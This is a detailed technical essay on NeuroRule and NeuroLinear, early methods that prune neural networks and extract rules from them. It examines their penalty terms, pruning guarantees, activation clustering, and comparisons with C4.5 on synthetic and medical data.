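The saturating part of the penalty pushes a weight of 0.1 toward zero ten times as hard as a weight of 1, and about 230 times as hard as a weight of 3. A small weight shrinks unless it greatly reduces the error, while a large one can stay with almost no extra penalty. Plain weight decay does not spare useful weights in this way.

But if the saturating part were the only penalty, little would stop large weights from growing further. The cross-entropy of a correctly classified case keeps falling as the weights grow, because an output never quite reaches 1. The quadratic part limits this growth, even when it is very weak. Goh and Abidi, who also used β = 10, gave it one ten-thousandth of the strength of the saturating part. At that ratio, it pushes harder than the saturating part only on weights above about 5.6.

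The saturating part of NeuroRule's penalty also affects how a network distributes weight between inputs that carry the same information. It adds 0.909 for a single weight of 1 but a total of 1.429 for two weights of 0.5. Weight decay favors the two smaller weights, as Hinton had noticed. NeuroRule's penalty therefore encourages the network to use one of two interchangeable inputs and drop the other. This makes for shorter rules, but it also means that the dense network may already differ from an ordinary one before pruning begins.

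According to Lu and colleagues, larger values of ε₁ and ε₂ allow more weights to be removed later but reduce accuracy somewhat. Goh and Abidi trained networks with penalties of different strengths and with no penalty. Stronger penalties let them prune more connections, up to a strength of 0.02, beyond which training no longer converged. At best, they removed about half of the connections while accuracy stayed high.

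Goh and Abidi's test is one of the few from the period that pruned ordinary networks as well as penalized ones. It indicates that the penalty created some of the redundancy that pruning then removed. But they only counted connections and did not check whether the penalized and ordinary networks produced the same outputs.

### When a connection can go

Lu and colleagues required every output to be within a margin η₁ of its target, with η₁ below 0.5, before they treated a case as properly learned. They then asked how far an output could move if they removed one connection. Take a connection of weight w from an input to a hidden unit, which feeds an output unit through a weight v:

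1. Every input is 0 or 1, so removing the connection changes the hidden unit's weighted sum by at most |w|.
2. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so the activation also changes by at most |w|.
3. The output unit multiplies the activation by v, so its weighted sum changes by at most |vw|.
4. The slope of the output curve is never more than 1/4, so the output changes by at most |vw| / 4.

If |vw| ≤ 4η₂ for every output unit, no output changes by more than η₂, so an output that was within η₁ of its target stays within η₁ + η₂ of it. If η₁ + η₂ is below 0.5, the output for the correct class stays above 0.5 and all the others stay below it, so the network still classifies the case correctly.

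NeuroRule removes a connection from a hidden unit to an output unit if its weight v satisfies |v| ≤ 4η₂. The hidden unit's activation lies between −1 and 1, so removing the connection changes the output by at most |v| / 4.

Lu and colleagues stated the result without proof and cited a then-unpublished paper by Setiono. Goh and Abidi reached the same limits with a linear approximation, which is reliable only for small changes. The four steps above use the steepest possible slopes instead, so the bound holds for changes of any size.

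With η₁ = 0.35 and η₂ = 0.1, for example, the limit on |vw| is 0.4. In the earlier unit with incoming weights of 4, 4 and 0.3, the third connection passes the test if v is 1 but fails if v is 3. Because a very small incoming weight can fail when outgoing weights are large, the pruning method needs the quadratic part of the penalty.

The test has to allow for the worst case, so it is often too cautious. When that unit had a threshold of 6, removing the third connection changed its activation by at most 0.03, a tenth of the 0.3 that the test assumes. When the threshold was 4.1, the activation changed by almost the full 0.3. The test uses only the weights, so it gives the same result in both cases.

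Goh and Abidi also tried hidden units with the same 0-to-1 curve as the output units. Its slope is at most 1/4, which raises the limit on |vw| from 4η₂ to 16η₂, so they expected these networks to be easier to prune. They were, but by much less than a factor of four. The higher limit is no advantage by itself, because a unit with the 0-to-1 curve needs incoming and outgoing weights that are each twice as large to do the same job as a tanh unit, since tanh(x) = 2/(1 + e^−2x) − 1. This makes |vw| four times as large too, which cancels the effect of the higher limit. The observed advantage probably came from differences in how training and the penalty affect the two kinds of unit.

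### The pruning loop

NeuroRule applies the test repeatedly:

1. Train the dense network to a chosen accuracy, with every correctly classified case within η₁ of its targets.
2. Remove every connection into a hidden unit for which |vw| ≤ 4η₂ at all output units.
3. Remove every connection out of a hidden unit for which |v| ≤ 4η₂.
4. If no connection qualified, remove the incoming connection with the smallest |vw|, using the largest v for each hidden unit.
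5. Retrain the remaining connections. Stop if accuracy has fallen below an acceptable level, and otherwise return to step 2.

*Rethinking Weight Decay for Efficient Neural Network Pruning* (2022) divides early pruning research into methods that estimate how much each weight contributes and methods that penalize weights during training. NeuroRule used both. The penalty produced small weights, which a test then identified for pruning.

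The guarantee behind the test covers much less than what the loop does. It applies to removing one connection, but step 2 removes every connection that qualifies. Suppose a hidden unit has a weighted sum of 0.2 and two active inputs, each with a weight of 0.2. It feeds the correct output through a weight of 2 and the wrong output through a weight of −2. The outputs are 0.65 and 0.35, so the case is just within η₁ = 0.35.

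| Connections removed | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| One | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Each connection has |vw| = 0.4 and passes the test, but removing both changes the network's answer. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) warn more generally against judging parts of a network one at a time, because their effects can cancel or overlap.

The guarantee also depends on the margin η₁, which Lu and colleagues enforced only for training cases that the network got right. On a new case, a single removal still can't change any output by more than η₂, but if the outputs were 0.52 and 0.48 before the removal, that can be enough to reverse the answer.

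Step 4 has no guarantee, because it removes a connection when none is small enough to remove safely. NeuroRule's product |vw| is a better measure than the plain weight size that Hassibi and Stork had criticized, since it includes the weight from the hidden unit to the output. But it doesn't account for how often the input is active or whether other connections could replace the one removed.

Finally, retraining in step 5 can change every remaining weight, so although the pruned network's connections are a subset of the dense network's, their weights may no longer match. Reed and Marks give an example in which pruning cut a network from 671 weights to 12, and retraining then rotated its boundary between the classes. Even if each round of removals were harmless, retraining could still lead to a different solution.

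### The run on Function 2

Lu and colleagues illustrated the method with one of ten artificial problems that Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami had devised for database research. Each case is a made-up person with nine attributes, including age, salary, commission, education, make of car and the size of a loan. Function 2 assigns a person to Group A if any of these conditions holds, and otherwise to Group B:

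- under 40, with a salary from 50,000 to 100,000;
- from 40 to 59, with a salary from 75,000 to 125,000;
- 60 or over, with a salary from 25,000 to 75,000.

The network was trained on 1,000 generated cases with 5% random perturbation. Eighty-six inputs, each 0 or 1, encoded the attributes. Numeric attributes used a thermometer code, in which each input indicates whether the value has reached a certain level. An 87th input, always 1, supplied the thresholds of the hidden units.

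The levels were 25,000 apart for salary and ten years apart for age, so every boundary in Function 2 coincided with one of the inputs. The network only had to select the ages that mattered, 40 and 60, from a short list.

The dense network had 87 inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. By Lu and colleagues' own formula, which multiplies the number of hidden units by the total number of inputs and outputs, it had 4 × (87 + 2) = 356 connections. They report 386, which must be a mistake because each hidden unit in a dense network has the same number of connections and 386 isn't divisible by four.

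They pruned for as long as accuracy on the training cases stayed above 90%. Only 17 connections remained, about 5% of the 356, along with three of the four hidden units. Six of these connections led to the outputs. The other eleven came from seven inputs:

| Input | Is 1 when | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salary is at least 125,000 | connected | | |
| 2 | Salary is at least 100,000 | | connected | |
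| 4 | Salary is at least 50,000 | | | connected |
| 5 | Salary is at least 25,000 | | | connected |
| 13 | Commission is above zero | connected | | connected |
| 15 | Age is at least 60 | connected | | connected |
| 17 | Age is at least 40 | connected | connected | connected |

Pruning removed all 67 inputs for education, car, zip code, house value, years of ownership and loan, none of which affects the class in Function 2. It also removed the input that supplied the thresholds, so each remaining hidden unit has a threshold of zero.

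Input 3, which indicates a salary of at least 75,000, is missing too, even though Function 2 uses that boundary twice. The pruned network gets the same information from commission. In these data, people who earn 75,000 or more receive no commission and everyone else receives at least 10,000, so input 13 is the opposite of input 3, apart from the noise. The dense network could have relied on either input or both. Lu and colleagues don't show its weights, so, as with Mozer and Smolensky's trains, there is no way to tell whether it already relied more on input 13 or pruning made it do so.

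The pruned network was 96.3% accurate on the training cases and made no errors on 1,000 test cases. For Function 2, the higher accuracy that Lu and colleagues report for their dense networks can therefore only refer to the training cases. The most likely explanation is that the dense network had memorized some of the noise and the pruned network had not. If the dense network had been right on all 1,000 training cases, for example, the two would have disagreed on 37 of them. The pruned network would then be a better description of Function 2 than the dense network was, and therefore an imperfect description of the dense network.

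Function 2 was also one of the easier problems. Lu and colleagues report results for eight of the ten functions. On five of these, the pruned network's training accuracy was between 90.1% and 91.9%. They acknowledge that the 90% limit largely determined these figures, and that a higher limit would leave more connections and might make the rules more complicated.

Those figures also show that the loop went beyond what its guarantee covered. If NeuroRule had removed only connections that were safe to remove together, and had left the other weights unchanged, every properly learned training case would still have been correct. Since the dense networks were more accurate, pruning and retraining must have changed some of their answers. On these five functions, the size of the pruned network depends on how much accuracy the experimenters were willing to give up as well as on what the network had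 learned.

### The method on other problems

The unpublished paper that Lu and colleagues relied on appeared two years later as *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks* (Setiono, 1997). Setiono tested the penalty and the pruning rules on three kinds of standard problem. The first was parity, the odd-or-even task that networks had often failed to learn with Hanson and Pratt's penalty. The second was contiguity, which depends on how many separate runs of active inputs a string contains. The third was the MONK's problems, which Hassibi and Stork had also used. For many of these problems, Setiono's pruned networks had fewer connections than any reported before.

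That is good evidence that the method finds small networks. Parity is a demanding test because every input matters, so pruning can't succeed just by discarding irrelevant ones. But the number of connections measures only size. Even if the dense and pruned networks both solve parity perfectly, the pruned one may do so in a different way.

The two networks can disagree more on real data, because neither is perfectly accurate. *Pattern Classification using Simplified Neural Networks with Pruning Algorithm* (Kamruzzaman and Hasan, 2010) used the same penalty and a very similar loop on three data sets. The last column gives the range of possible fidelity between the two networks, calculated from their accuracies, assuming both were measured on the same cases.

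| Problem | Dense network accuracy | Pruned network accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.1% | 96.6% | 93.8% to 99.5% |
| Diabetes | 77.3% | 75.3% | 52.6% to 97.9% |
| Types of glass | 65.3% | 63.3% | 28.6% to 98.0% |

Pruning reduced the breast cancer network from nine inputs and three hidden units to three inputs and one hidden unit, and its answers can't have changed much. Kamruzzaman and Hasan considered the loss of accuracy acceptable on all three problems. On the glass data, though, the original and pruned networks could disagree on most cases even though accuracy fell by only two percentage points.

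## How NeuroRule turned the pruned network into rules

Pruning left the network for Function 2 with seven inputs, three hidden units and 17 connections, but Lu and colleagues still found it very difficult to say how its outputs depended on its inputs. Their rule extraction algorithm, RX, first rounds the hidden activations to a few values. It then finds rules that predict the classes from those values, finds rules that predict those values from the inputs, and combines the two sets.

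### Rounding the hidden activations

RX discretizes each hidden unit separately. A tolerance ε, between 0 and 1, determines how far apart two activations can be and still count as the same. The algorithm goes through the training cases once:

1. The unit's activation for the first case becomes the value of the first cluster.
2. For each later case, RX finds the cluster whose value is closest to the unit's activation. If the distance is at most ε, the case joins that cluster. Otherwise its activation starts a new one.
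3. After the last case, the average of all the activations in a cluster becomes the cluster's value.
4. RX runs the network again with every activation replaced by the value of its cluster, and measures the accuracy.
5. If the accuracy is below the required level, RX reduces ε and starts again from step 1.

A cluster keeps its starting value until the pass is over, so the number of clusters and their final values can depend on the order of the cases. Suppose a unit has activations of −0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and ε is 0.6. If the activations are processed in the order 0.1, −0.4, 0.4, 0.9, −0.9, the unit ends up with three clusters, at −0.9, 0.03 and 0.9. In the order −0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.9, −0.9, it ends up with two, at −0.65 and 0.47.

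With ε = 0.6, a unit can have at most four clusters, because their starting values must be more than 0.6 apart and activations range only from −1 to 1. But two activations in the same cluster can differ by as much as 1.2. Rounding this coarse could easily change the network's answers, so RX needs the check in step 4.

That check measures the discretized network's accuracy, not its fidelity to the pruned network. The pruned network for Function 2 classified 963 of the 1,000 training cases correctly. A discretized network that got the same number right would pass, even if its 37 errors were all on different cases, so that the two networks agreed on only 926. Lu and colleagues report that rounding preserved the accuracy, but they don't report how many answers it changed.

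With a small enough ε, the discretized network always gives the same outputs as the pruned one on the training cases. The inputs are all 0 or 1, so each hidden unit has a finite number of possible activations, and reducing ε eventually puts each one in its own cluster. But the rules may be far too long with so many clusters. Pruning helps because a unit with only two inputs left has at most four possible activations.

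For Function 2, a tolerance of 0.6 was small enough to preserve the accuracy and gave these clusters:

| Hidden unit | Inputs | Cluster values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 5 | −1, 0.24, 1 |

The zeros occur because pruning had removed the input that supplied the thresholds, so a hidden unit whose inputs are all 0 has an activation of exactly tanh(0) = 0. Unit 2's activation is therefore 0 when both its inputs are off, and it is close to 1 when either is on. RX didn't have to force these two levels on the pruned network. The dense network could still give its units thresholds, so its activations might not have had the same levels.

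### From hidden units to classes

The clusters allow 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations of hidden activations. RX calculates the network's two outputs for each of them. The Group A output is the larger in only five:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Group A output | Group B output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
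| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The algorithm then looks for what it calls perfect rules, which reproduce the whole table without error. Three are enough. A case belongs to Group A if

- unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 is at −1, whatever unit 1 does;
- unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 at 1 and unit 3 at −1;
- unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 at 0 and unit 3 at 0.24.

Every other combination leads to Group B. A table of 18 rows is short enough to work through by hand, but each additional hidden unit multiplies the number of rows by its number of clusters. Ten units with three clusters each would need 59,049 rows.

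The outputs also make it possible to work out the weights that Lu and colleagues did not print. All 18 values of the Group A output fit the following formula to within 0.01:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(4.0α₁ + 7.6α₂ + 6.1α₃))

A positive activation in any of the three hidden units therefore counts against Group A, and a negative one counts in its favor. The exponent has no constant term, so the output is exactly 0.5 when all three activations are 0.

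### From inputs to hidden units

Only five different activation values appear in the three rules: −1 for unit 1, 0 and 1 for unit 2, and −1 and 0.24 for unit 3. RX next looks for the inputs that produce each of them. (If a unit still has too many inputs, it can train a small separate network to simplify that unit.)

Reading these rules requires care with input 17. Lu and colleagues remark at one point that it is 1 for ages 20 to 40, but under their thermometer code it is 1 for everyone aged 40 or over, and their final rules make sense only on that reading. Decoded in that way, the rules that Lu and colleagues give for the hidden units are:

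| Hidden unit | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Some commission |
| 1 | −1 | Salary below 125,000, no commission, age 40 to 59 |
| 2 | 1 | Salary at least 100,000, or age at least 40 |
| 2 | 0 | Salary below 100,000 and age under 40 |
| 3 | −1 | No commission |
| 3 | −1 | Salary at least 25,000 and age at least 60 |
| 3 | 0.24 | Salary at least 50,000, some commission, age under 40 |
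| 3 | 0.24 | Salary below 25,000, some commission, age at least 60 |

The network assigns the right classes, but none of its hidden units corresponds to one of the three conditions in Function 2. A 50-year-old earning 90,000 and a 65-year-old earning 40,000 are in Group A under different conditions, yet they produce the same hidden activations (−1, 1 and −1). A 30-year-old earning 60,000 and a 30-year-old earning 90,000 meet the same condition but produce different activations.

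### Putting the rules together

In the last stage, RX replaces every statement about a hidden unit with the input conditions that produce it. The rule "unit 2 at 0 and unit 3 at −1" gives two candidates, because two different input conditions put unit 3 at −1. The first, "no commission", gives a usable rule that covers people under 40 with a salary below 100,000 and no commission. The second requires an age of at least 60, but unit 2 is at 0 only for people under 40, so RX drops that candidate.

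The rule "unit 1 at −1, unit 2 at 1 and unit 3 at −1" has two possible conditions for each unit and so eight candidates. Four contradict themselves, two are special cases of others, and two remain. The third hidden rule gives one more, making four in total. In the generated data, people receive a commission only if they earn less than 75,000, so each rule covers a definite salary band:

| Rule | Conditions for Group A | Salaries covered in the data |
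|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salary below 100,000, no commission, under 40 | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| 2 | Salary at least 25,000, some commission, 60 or over | 25,000 to 75,000 |
| 3 | Salary below 125,000, no commission, 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 4 | Salary 50,000 to 100,000, some commission, under 40 | 50,000 to 75,000 |

Everyone else is in Group B. Rules 1 and 4 together cover salaries from 50,000 to 100,000 for people under 40, so the four rules match Function 2 exactly, as Lu and colleagues point out. The pruned network also classified every test case correctly, so the rules must have agreed with it on all of them. Nobody measured the rules' fidelity to the pruned network, but it was therefore perfect on data of this kind.

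The final rules no longer mention the hidden units. A database user would consider that an advantage, but someone who wants to know how the network works would learn more from the intermediate rules.

### A person the data never contained

The match with Function 2 depends on the link between salary and commission. Function 2 puts a 30-year-old who earns 30,000 and receives no commission in Group B, because people under 40 must earn at least 50,000 to be in Group A. Rule 1 puts the same person in Group A.

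The pruned network makes the same mistake. Only one of its seven inputs is on, the one for a salary of at least 25,000, and it connects only to unit 3. The weight on that connection must be negative, because switching the input on moves unit 3 from 0.24 to −1 for people of 60 or over with a commission. Units 1 and 2 stay at 0 and unit 3 is negative, which favors Group A. So Rule 1 correctly predicts an error that doesn't show up in the network's perfect test score, and finding such errors makes rule extraction worthwhile.

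If the salary is 20,000 instead, the rules no longer describe the network. All seven inputs and every hidden activation are 0, and both outputs are exactly 0.5, so the pruned network doesn't choose a group. The discretized network rounds unit 3's activation to the nearest level, 0.24, which gives outputs of 0.18 and 0.82 and puts the person in Group B, while Rule 1 still puts them in Group A.

The discrepancy comes from the intermediate rule that unit 3 is at −1 whenever there is no commission. In the network, the inputs for salaries of at least 25,000 and at least 50,000 push the unit to −1. Everyone without a commission in the data earns at least 75,000, which switches both inputs on, so the rule can omit them without making an error on the data. The rule is therefore accurate for those people but is an incomplete description of the unit.

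Lu and colleagues' published version of Rule 4 omits the requirement of some commission that RX derives, so it covers every salary from 50,000 to 100,000 for people under 40. This makes Rule 1 unnecessary, because the only people Rule 1 adds are those under 40 who earn less than 50,000 and have no commission, and Function 2 puts them in Group B. Deleting Rule 1 would therefore make the rules more accurate outside the data, but less faithful to the pruned network, which puts the 30-year-old on 30,000 in Group A.

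### Why commission?

The network's reliance on commission made sense because, for people near the boundary, commission was a better guide to the true salary band than the recorded salary was. The program that generated the data first determined each person's class and commission from the true salary. It then added the 5% perturbation by shifting each numeric value by up to 2.5% of its range, which is up to 3,250 for salary. Someone with a true salary of 76,000 could therefore appear in the training data with 74,000. But the shifts were too small to close the gap between no commission and the smallest one, 10,000.

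C4.5, which doesn't use a neural network, also found this link. One of its rules puts people in Group A if they earn at most 98,469, have no commission and are no older than 60, so it would misclassify the same 30-year-old on 30,000. This suggests that the link was a prominent pattern in the data and not a product of pruning, which makes it more likely that the dense network used commission too. But the dense network could have put the 30-year-old in Group B if it relied mostly on its input for a salary of at least 75,000, which pruning removed.

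### The comparison with C4.5

Lu and colleagues compared the accuracy of their pruned networks with that of C4.5 on eight functions, using 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases for each:

| Function | Pruned network, test | C4.5, test | Pruned network, training | C4.5, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
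| 4 | 92.9% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 94.4% | 90.4% | 96.8% |
| 6 | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| 7 | 91.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| 9 | 90.9% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 94.4% |

On the test cases, the pruned networks did better than the decision trees on functions 2, 3 and 4, tied on function 1 and did worse on the other four. The differences on functions 6 and 9 are less than one percentage point and could be chance. Lu and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which is fair. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the extracted rules "usually have a lower classification error rate" than rules from decision trees. The table doesn't support that, and it gives the accuracy of the networks, not of the rules.

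On Function 2, the pruned network seems to have ignored the noise. A simple calculation shows that rules with exactly the right boundaries would still misclassify 3% to 4% of the perturbed training cases, because the noise moves that many people across a boundary. The pruned network misclassified 3.7%. C4.5 misclassified only 1.3%, so it must have fitted some of the noise. One of its rules puts people aged 51 or under in Group A if they earn between 125,706 and 127,088, although Function 2 puts all such people in Group B. Only five or six of the 1,000 training cases would meet the rule's conditions.

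NeuroRule also produced fewer rules. For Function 2, a companion program that turns C4.5's trees into rules produced 18, eight for Group A and ten for Group B. NeuroRule produced four for Group A and a default that put everyone else in Group B, so the fairer comparison is four with eight. C4.5's rules were also harder to read. They contained boundaries such as 45,910, 51,638 and 98,469, and two rules used the value of a house or the size of a loan, which have no effect on the class.

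But NeuroRule had an advantage, because the steps of its thermometer code already included every boundary in Function 2. The network could not have put a boundary at 98,469. C4.5 had to find its boundaries among the raw, noisy values, and some of its errors came from missing them slightly. For example, the upper salary limit in Function 2 for people aged 40 to 59 is 125,000, but the corresponding C4.5 rule stopped at a salary of 121,461 and an age of 57. Those two cut-offs alone would misclassify about 1.5% to 1.8% of all cases, and C4.5's total error on the test cases was 4%.

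If Lu and colleagues had divided salary at multiples of 20,000, NeuroRule would have been less accurate than C4.5. Even the best possible rules would have had to use 40,000 or 60,000 in place of 50,000, 120,000 in place of 125,000, and 20,000 in place of 25,000, although commission would still have supplied the boundary at 75,000. Such rules would misclassify about 5% of cases. A fair test would have given both programs the same inputs. The comparison shows that NeuroRule could pick the right few boundaries from a short list that contained them and could discard dozens of irrelevant inputs, but it doesn't show that the network was better at finding boundaries.

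### Function 4

Function 4 is a harder test because the salary band for Group A depends on education level (0 to 4) as well as age. For people under 40, the band is 25,000 to 75,000 at levels 0 and 1 and 50,000 to 100,000 at levels 2 to 4. From 40 to 59, it is 50,000 to 100,000 at levels 1 to 3 and 75,000 to 125,000 at levels 0 and 4. From 60 on, the bands are the same as for people under 40.

NeuroRule extracted five rules for Group A, against ten from C4.5, one of which depended on the make of a person's car. Lu and colleagues applied their five to test sets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 cases. These are the results for the largest:

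| Age | Education | Salary | Cases covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 59 | 0 or 1 | 75,000 to 100,000 | 239 | 100.0% |
| Under 60 | 2 to 4 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 1,463 | 92.3% |
| Under 60 | 0 or 1 | 50,000 to 75,000 | 503 | 78.3% |
| 60 or over | 0 or 1 | Below 75,000 | 597 | 89.4% |
| 60 or over | 2 to 4 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 802 | 100.0% |

On the 1,000-case set, the three imperfect rules were 93.9%, 82.6% and 82.4% accurate, in the same order. The last two figures are based on only about 50 cases each.

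All five rules divide education only between levels 1 and 2, but for people aged 40 to 59, Function 4 also divides it between levels 0 and 1 and between levels 3 and 4. The rules therefore wrongly put people in that age range with education level 0 or 4 in Group A if they earn between 50,000 and 75,000, which is too little. The rule for older people with little education also lacks the function's lower limit of 25,000.

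These mistakes add up to about 285 cases in 10,000. The published figures show only how often a rule is right when it applies, so they leave out the members of Group A that the rules miss. These are people under 40 with little education who earn from 25,000 to 50,000, and people aged 40 to 59 at education levels 0 and 4 who earn from 100,000 to 125,000. Given how the data were generated, they should make up about another 510 cases in 10,000, or 13% of Group A, which means the table omits most of the errors.

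Counting both kinds of error, the rules are about 92% accurate, close to the pruned network's 92.9% on its test cases. This supports Lu and colleagues' statement that extraction preserved the pruned network's accuracy, though the rules' fidelity to the network on the same cases could still be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

Lu and colleagues attribute the imperfect rules to the pruned network's imperfect accuracy, which depended partly on their 90% limit for pruning. The more accurate dense network may have treated education levels 0 and 4 differently from the levels between them, as Function 4 does, or it may only have fitted more noise in the training data. Someone who used the five rules to explain the dense network would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it had never learned those distinctions.

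### "The network can be understood"

NeuroRule trained a network in order to find rules about a database. *Effective Data Mining Using Neural Networks* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1996), a journal version, had the same aim. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the rules describe the dense network, because users can test them on new records. The four rules for Function 2 are better than anything C4.5 found, as long as commission continues to depend on salary.

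In the same year, Setiono and Liu argued that neural networks were known as black boxes only because nobody had a proper technique for opening them. They wrote that with their algorithm, rules could explain a network's predictions, and "thereby, the network can be understood". They repeated the point the next year in *Symbolic representation of neural networks* (1996), an article for the magazine *Computer*, where they promised to make each prediction "explicit and understandable".

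Function 2 supports this claim if "the network" means the pruned one. The intermediate rules describe what each hidden unit does on the data, and the final rules agree with the network on every test case. They also predict the network's mistake on one person outside the data, although they fail on another such person. A reader who has followed the derivation understands the pruned network fairly well.

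The claim is much weaker for the dense network, the one people had called a black box. Setiono and Liu contrasted neural networks with decision trees because the networks generally predicted better. But in the NeuroRule experiments, the rules came from the pruned networks, which were less accurate than the dense ones and no better than C4.5 on at least half of the functions. Lu and colleagues did not tabulate the dense network's accuracy or report how often the rules agreed with it. They had already trained that network, so counting the agreements would have taken only one more pass through the test cases.

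## Later versions and rival penalties, 1997 to 2011

NeuroRule had four limitations: it worked poorly when hidden units kept many inputs, it accepted only inputs of 0 or 1, it retrained the network after every round of pruning, and it could sort cases into classes but not predict a number. Setiono and colleagues worked on all four, while other researchers tried different penalties. Some of these changes brought the rules closer to the originally trained network, and others took them further from it.

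### Replacing a hidden unit with a new network

Pruning does not always leave a hidden unit with few inputs. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, dealt with such units by training another network for each of them. The extra steps come after pruning and discretization:

1. Split the unit into several output units of a new network, one for each of its discrete values. If the values are −1, 0.24 and 1, a training case at 0.24 gets the targets 0, 1 and 0.
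2. Connect the new network to the old unit's inputs, insert a hidden layer, then train and prune it.
3. Repeat the procedure on the new hidden units until each has few inputs.

In the NeuroRule experiments, only one problem, a genetic one with 60 attributes, had needed this step. Setiono demonstrated it on splice junctions and sonar echoes, and described the resulting rule sets as reasonably compact and highly accurate.

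Splitting amounts to pedagogical extraction on a single unit, because the new network learns from the unit's inputs and values and doesn't use its weights. Suppose a unit has six binary inputs and is on when at least three of them are on. Describing it directly takes 20 rules, one for each set of three inputs. If inputs 1 to 3 always have the same value in the training data, and so do inputs 4 to 6, a new network can ignore four of the six inputs. The rules then reduce to "x₁ or x₄", which is correct for every training case. But this is wrong for a new case in which only x₁ is on, because the original unit would be off.

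Splitting therefore takes the rules further from the dense network, because each split adds another training run in which one solution can replace another.

### Conditions that combine several attributes

NeuroRule's users had to cut continuous attributes into ranges before training. In NeuroLinear, Setiono and Liu fed the continuous values straight into the network, as someone training an ordinary network would. That removed one source of distortion, but it changed the form of the rules. Each condition now compares a weighted sum of attributes with a threshold:

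c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ < γ

On a graph of two attributes, such a condition is a slanting line. C4.5 can draw only horizontal and vertical lines, so it must approximate a slanting boundary with a staircase, and more steps require more rules.

NeuroLinear rounds the hidden activations with Chi2, a program that starts with a separate interval for every distinct activation and then merges neighbors. For each neighboring pair it calculates

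χ² = Σ (A − E)² / E

The sum runs over both intervals and all classes. A is the number of cases of a class in an interval, and E is the number expected if the two intervals had the same mix of classes. Suppose one interval contains 8 sick patients and 2 healthy ones. χ² is 0.27 if its neighbor contains 7 sick and 3 healthy, and 9.9 if its neighbor contains 1 sick and 9 healthy.

Chi2 merges the pair of intervals with the lowest χ², provided that value is below a limit, and raises the limit when no pair is below it. It stops merging a unit's intervals when the next merger would put two cases of different classes in the same intervals for every hidden unit. NeuroRule's clustering used only the distance between activations. Chi2 can merge activations that are far apart if the difference doesn't affect the class, and keep close ones separate if it does.

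Setiono and Liu illustrate the method on heart disease data from 297 patients, with 13 attributes each. They used 90% of the patients for training. The dense network had four hidden units and 108 connections. Pruning it while keeping training accuracy at 85% or higher left two hidden units and 10 connections.

The first hidden unit receives only the patient's sex, so it has just two possible activations, 0 for women and 0.77 for men. The second has seven inputs, and Chi2 divided its activations into three intervals, with boundaries at 0.05 and 0.47. NeuroLinear's two rules for "healthy" then reduce to a single score with a different limit for each sex:

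| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Resting blood pressure | 1 per mm Hg |
| ST depression (a change in the heart's electrical trace with exercise) | 21.87 per mm |
| Exercise brings on chest pain | +47.83 |
| Trace slopes upward at peak exercise | −65.93 |
| Chest pain unrelated to the heart | −71.02 |
| No major vessel shows up under X-ray | −100.36 |
| Typical heart-related chest pain | −138.20 |

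The rules classify a man as healthy if the total is at most 53.95 and a woman as healthy if it is at most 90.07. For example, a man with a blood pressure of 130, an ST depression of 1 and no visible vessels scores 51.51 and counts as healthy. At a blood pressure of 133 he scores 54.51 and counts as ill, while a woman with the same readings would count as healthy.

In this form, a doctor could work out the score on paper and would probably question the last line, which treats typical heart pain as a strong sign of health. But readers can miss simple facts in a weighted sum if they don't know the range of each attribute. Setiono and Liu's base case is a woman with none of the yes-or-no findings in the table. The rule classifies her as healthy if her blood pressure plus 21.87 times her ST depression is at most 90.07. The lowest blood pressure in the data is 94, so the rule classifies all such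 women as ill.

The rules form 48 inequalities when written separately for each combination of yes-or-no findings. (Setiono and Liu count 24, but they leave out the input for visible vessels.) The much shorter score reproduces all 48 with seven weights and two limits.

The rules and the pruned network had the same accuracy, 86.14% on the training patients and 80% on the 30 test patients, but they are not quite the same classifier. The output unit has no threshold, so for women the network's answer changes where the second hidden unit's activation is 0, which corresponds to a score of 94. Chi2 put the boundary at an activation of 0.05, or 90.07 points. The network would therefore classify a woman with 92 points as healthy, while the rules would classify her as ill.

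Setiono and Liu also tested 100 networks on each of five problems:

| Problem | C4.5 accuracy | Pruned network accuracy | NeuroLinear accuracy | C4.5 rules | NeuroLinear rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 84.2% | 83.8% | 83.6% | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Boston housing | 83.8% | 81.5% | 80.6% | 15.2 | 3.1 |
| Heart disease | 75.5% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 12.9 | 5.7 |
| Breast cancer | 95.3% | 94.6% | 95.7% | 8.9 | 2.9 |
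| Sonar | 85.6% | 88.6% | 85.4% | 9.7 | 7.0 |

None of the differences in accuracy between the two sets of rules is statistically significant, but all the differences in the number of rules are. However, counting rules favors NeuroLinear, because a NeuroLinear condition can contain every attribute that survives pruning (up to 60 on the sonar data), while a C4.5 condition tests only one.

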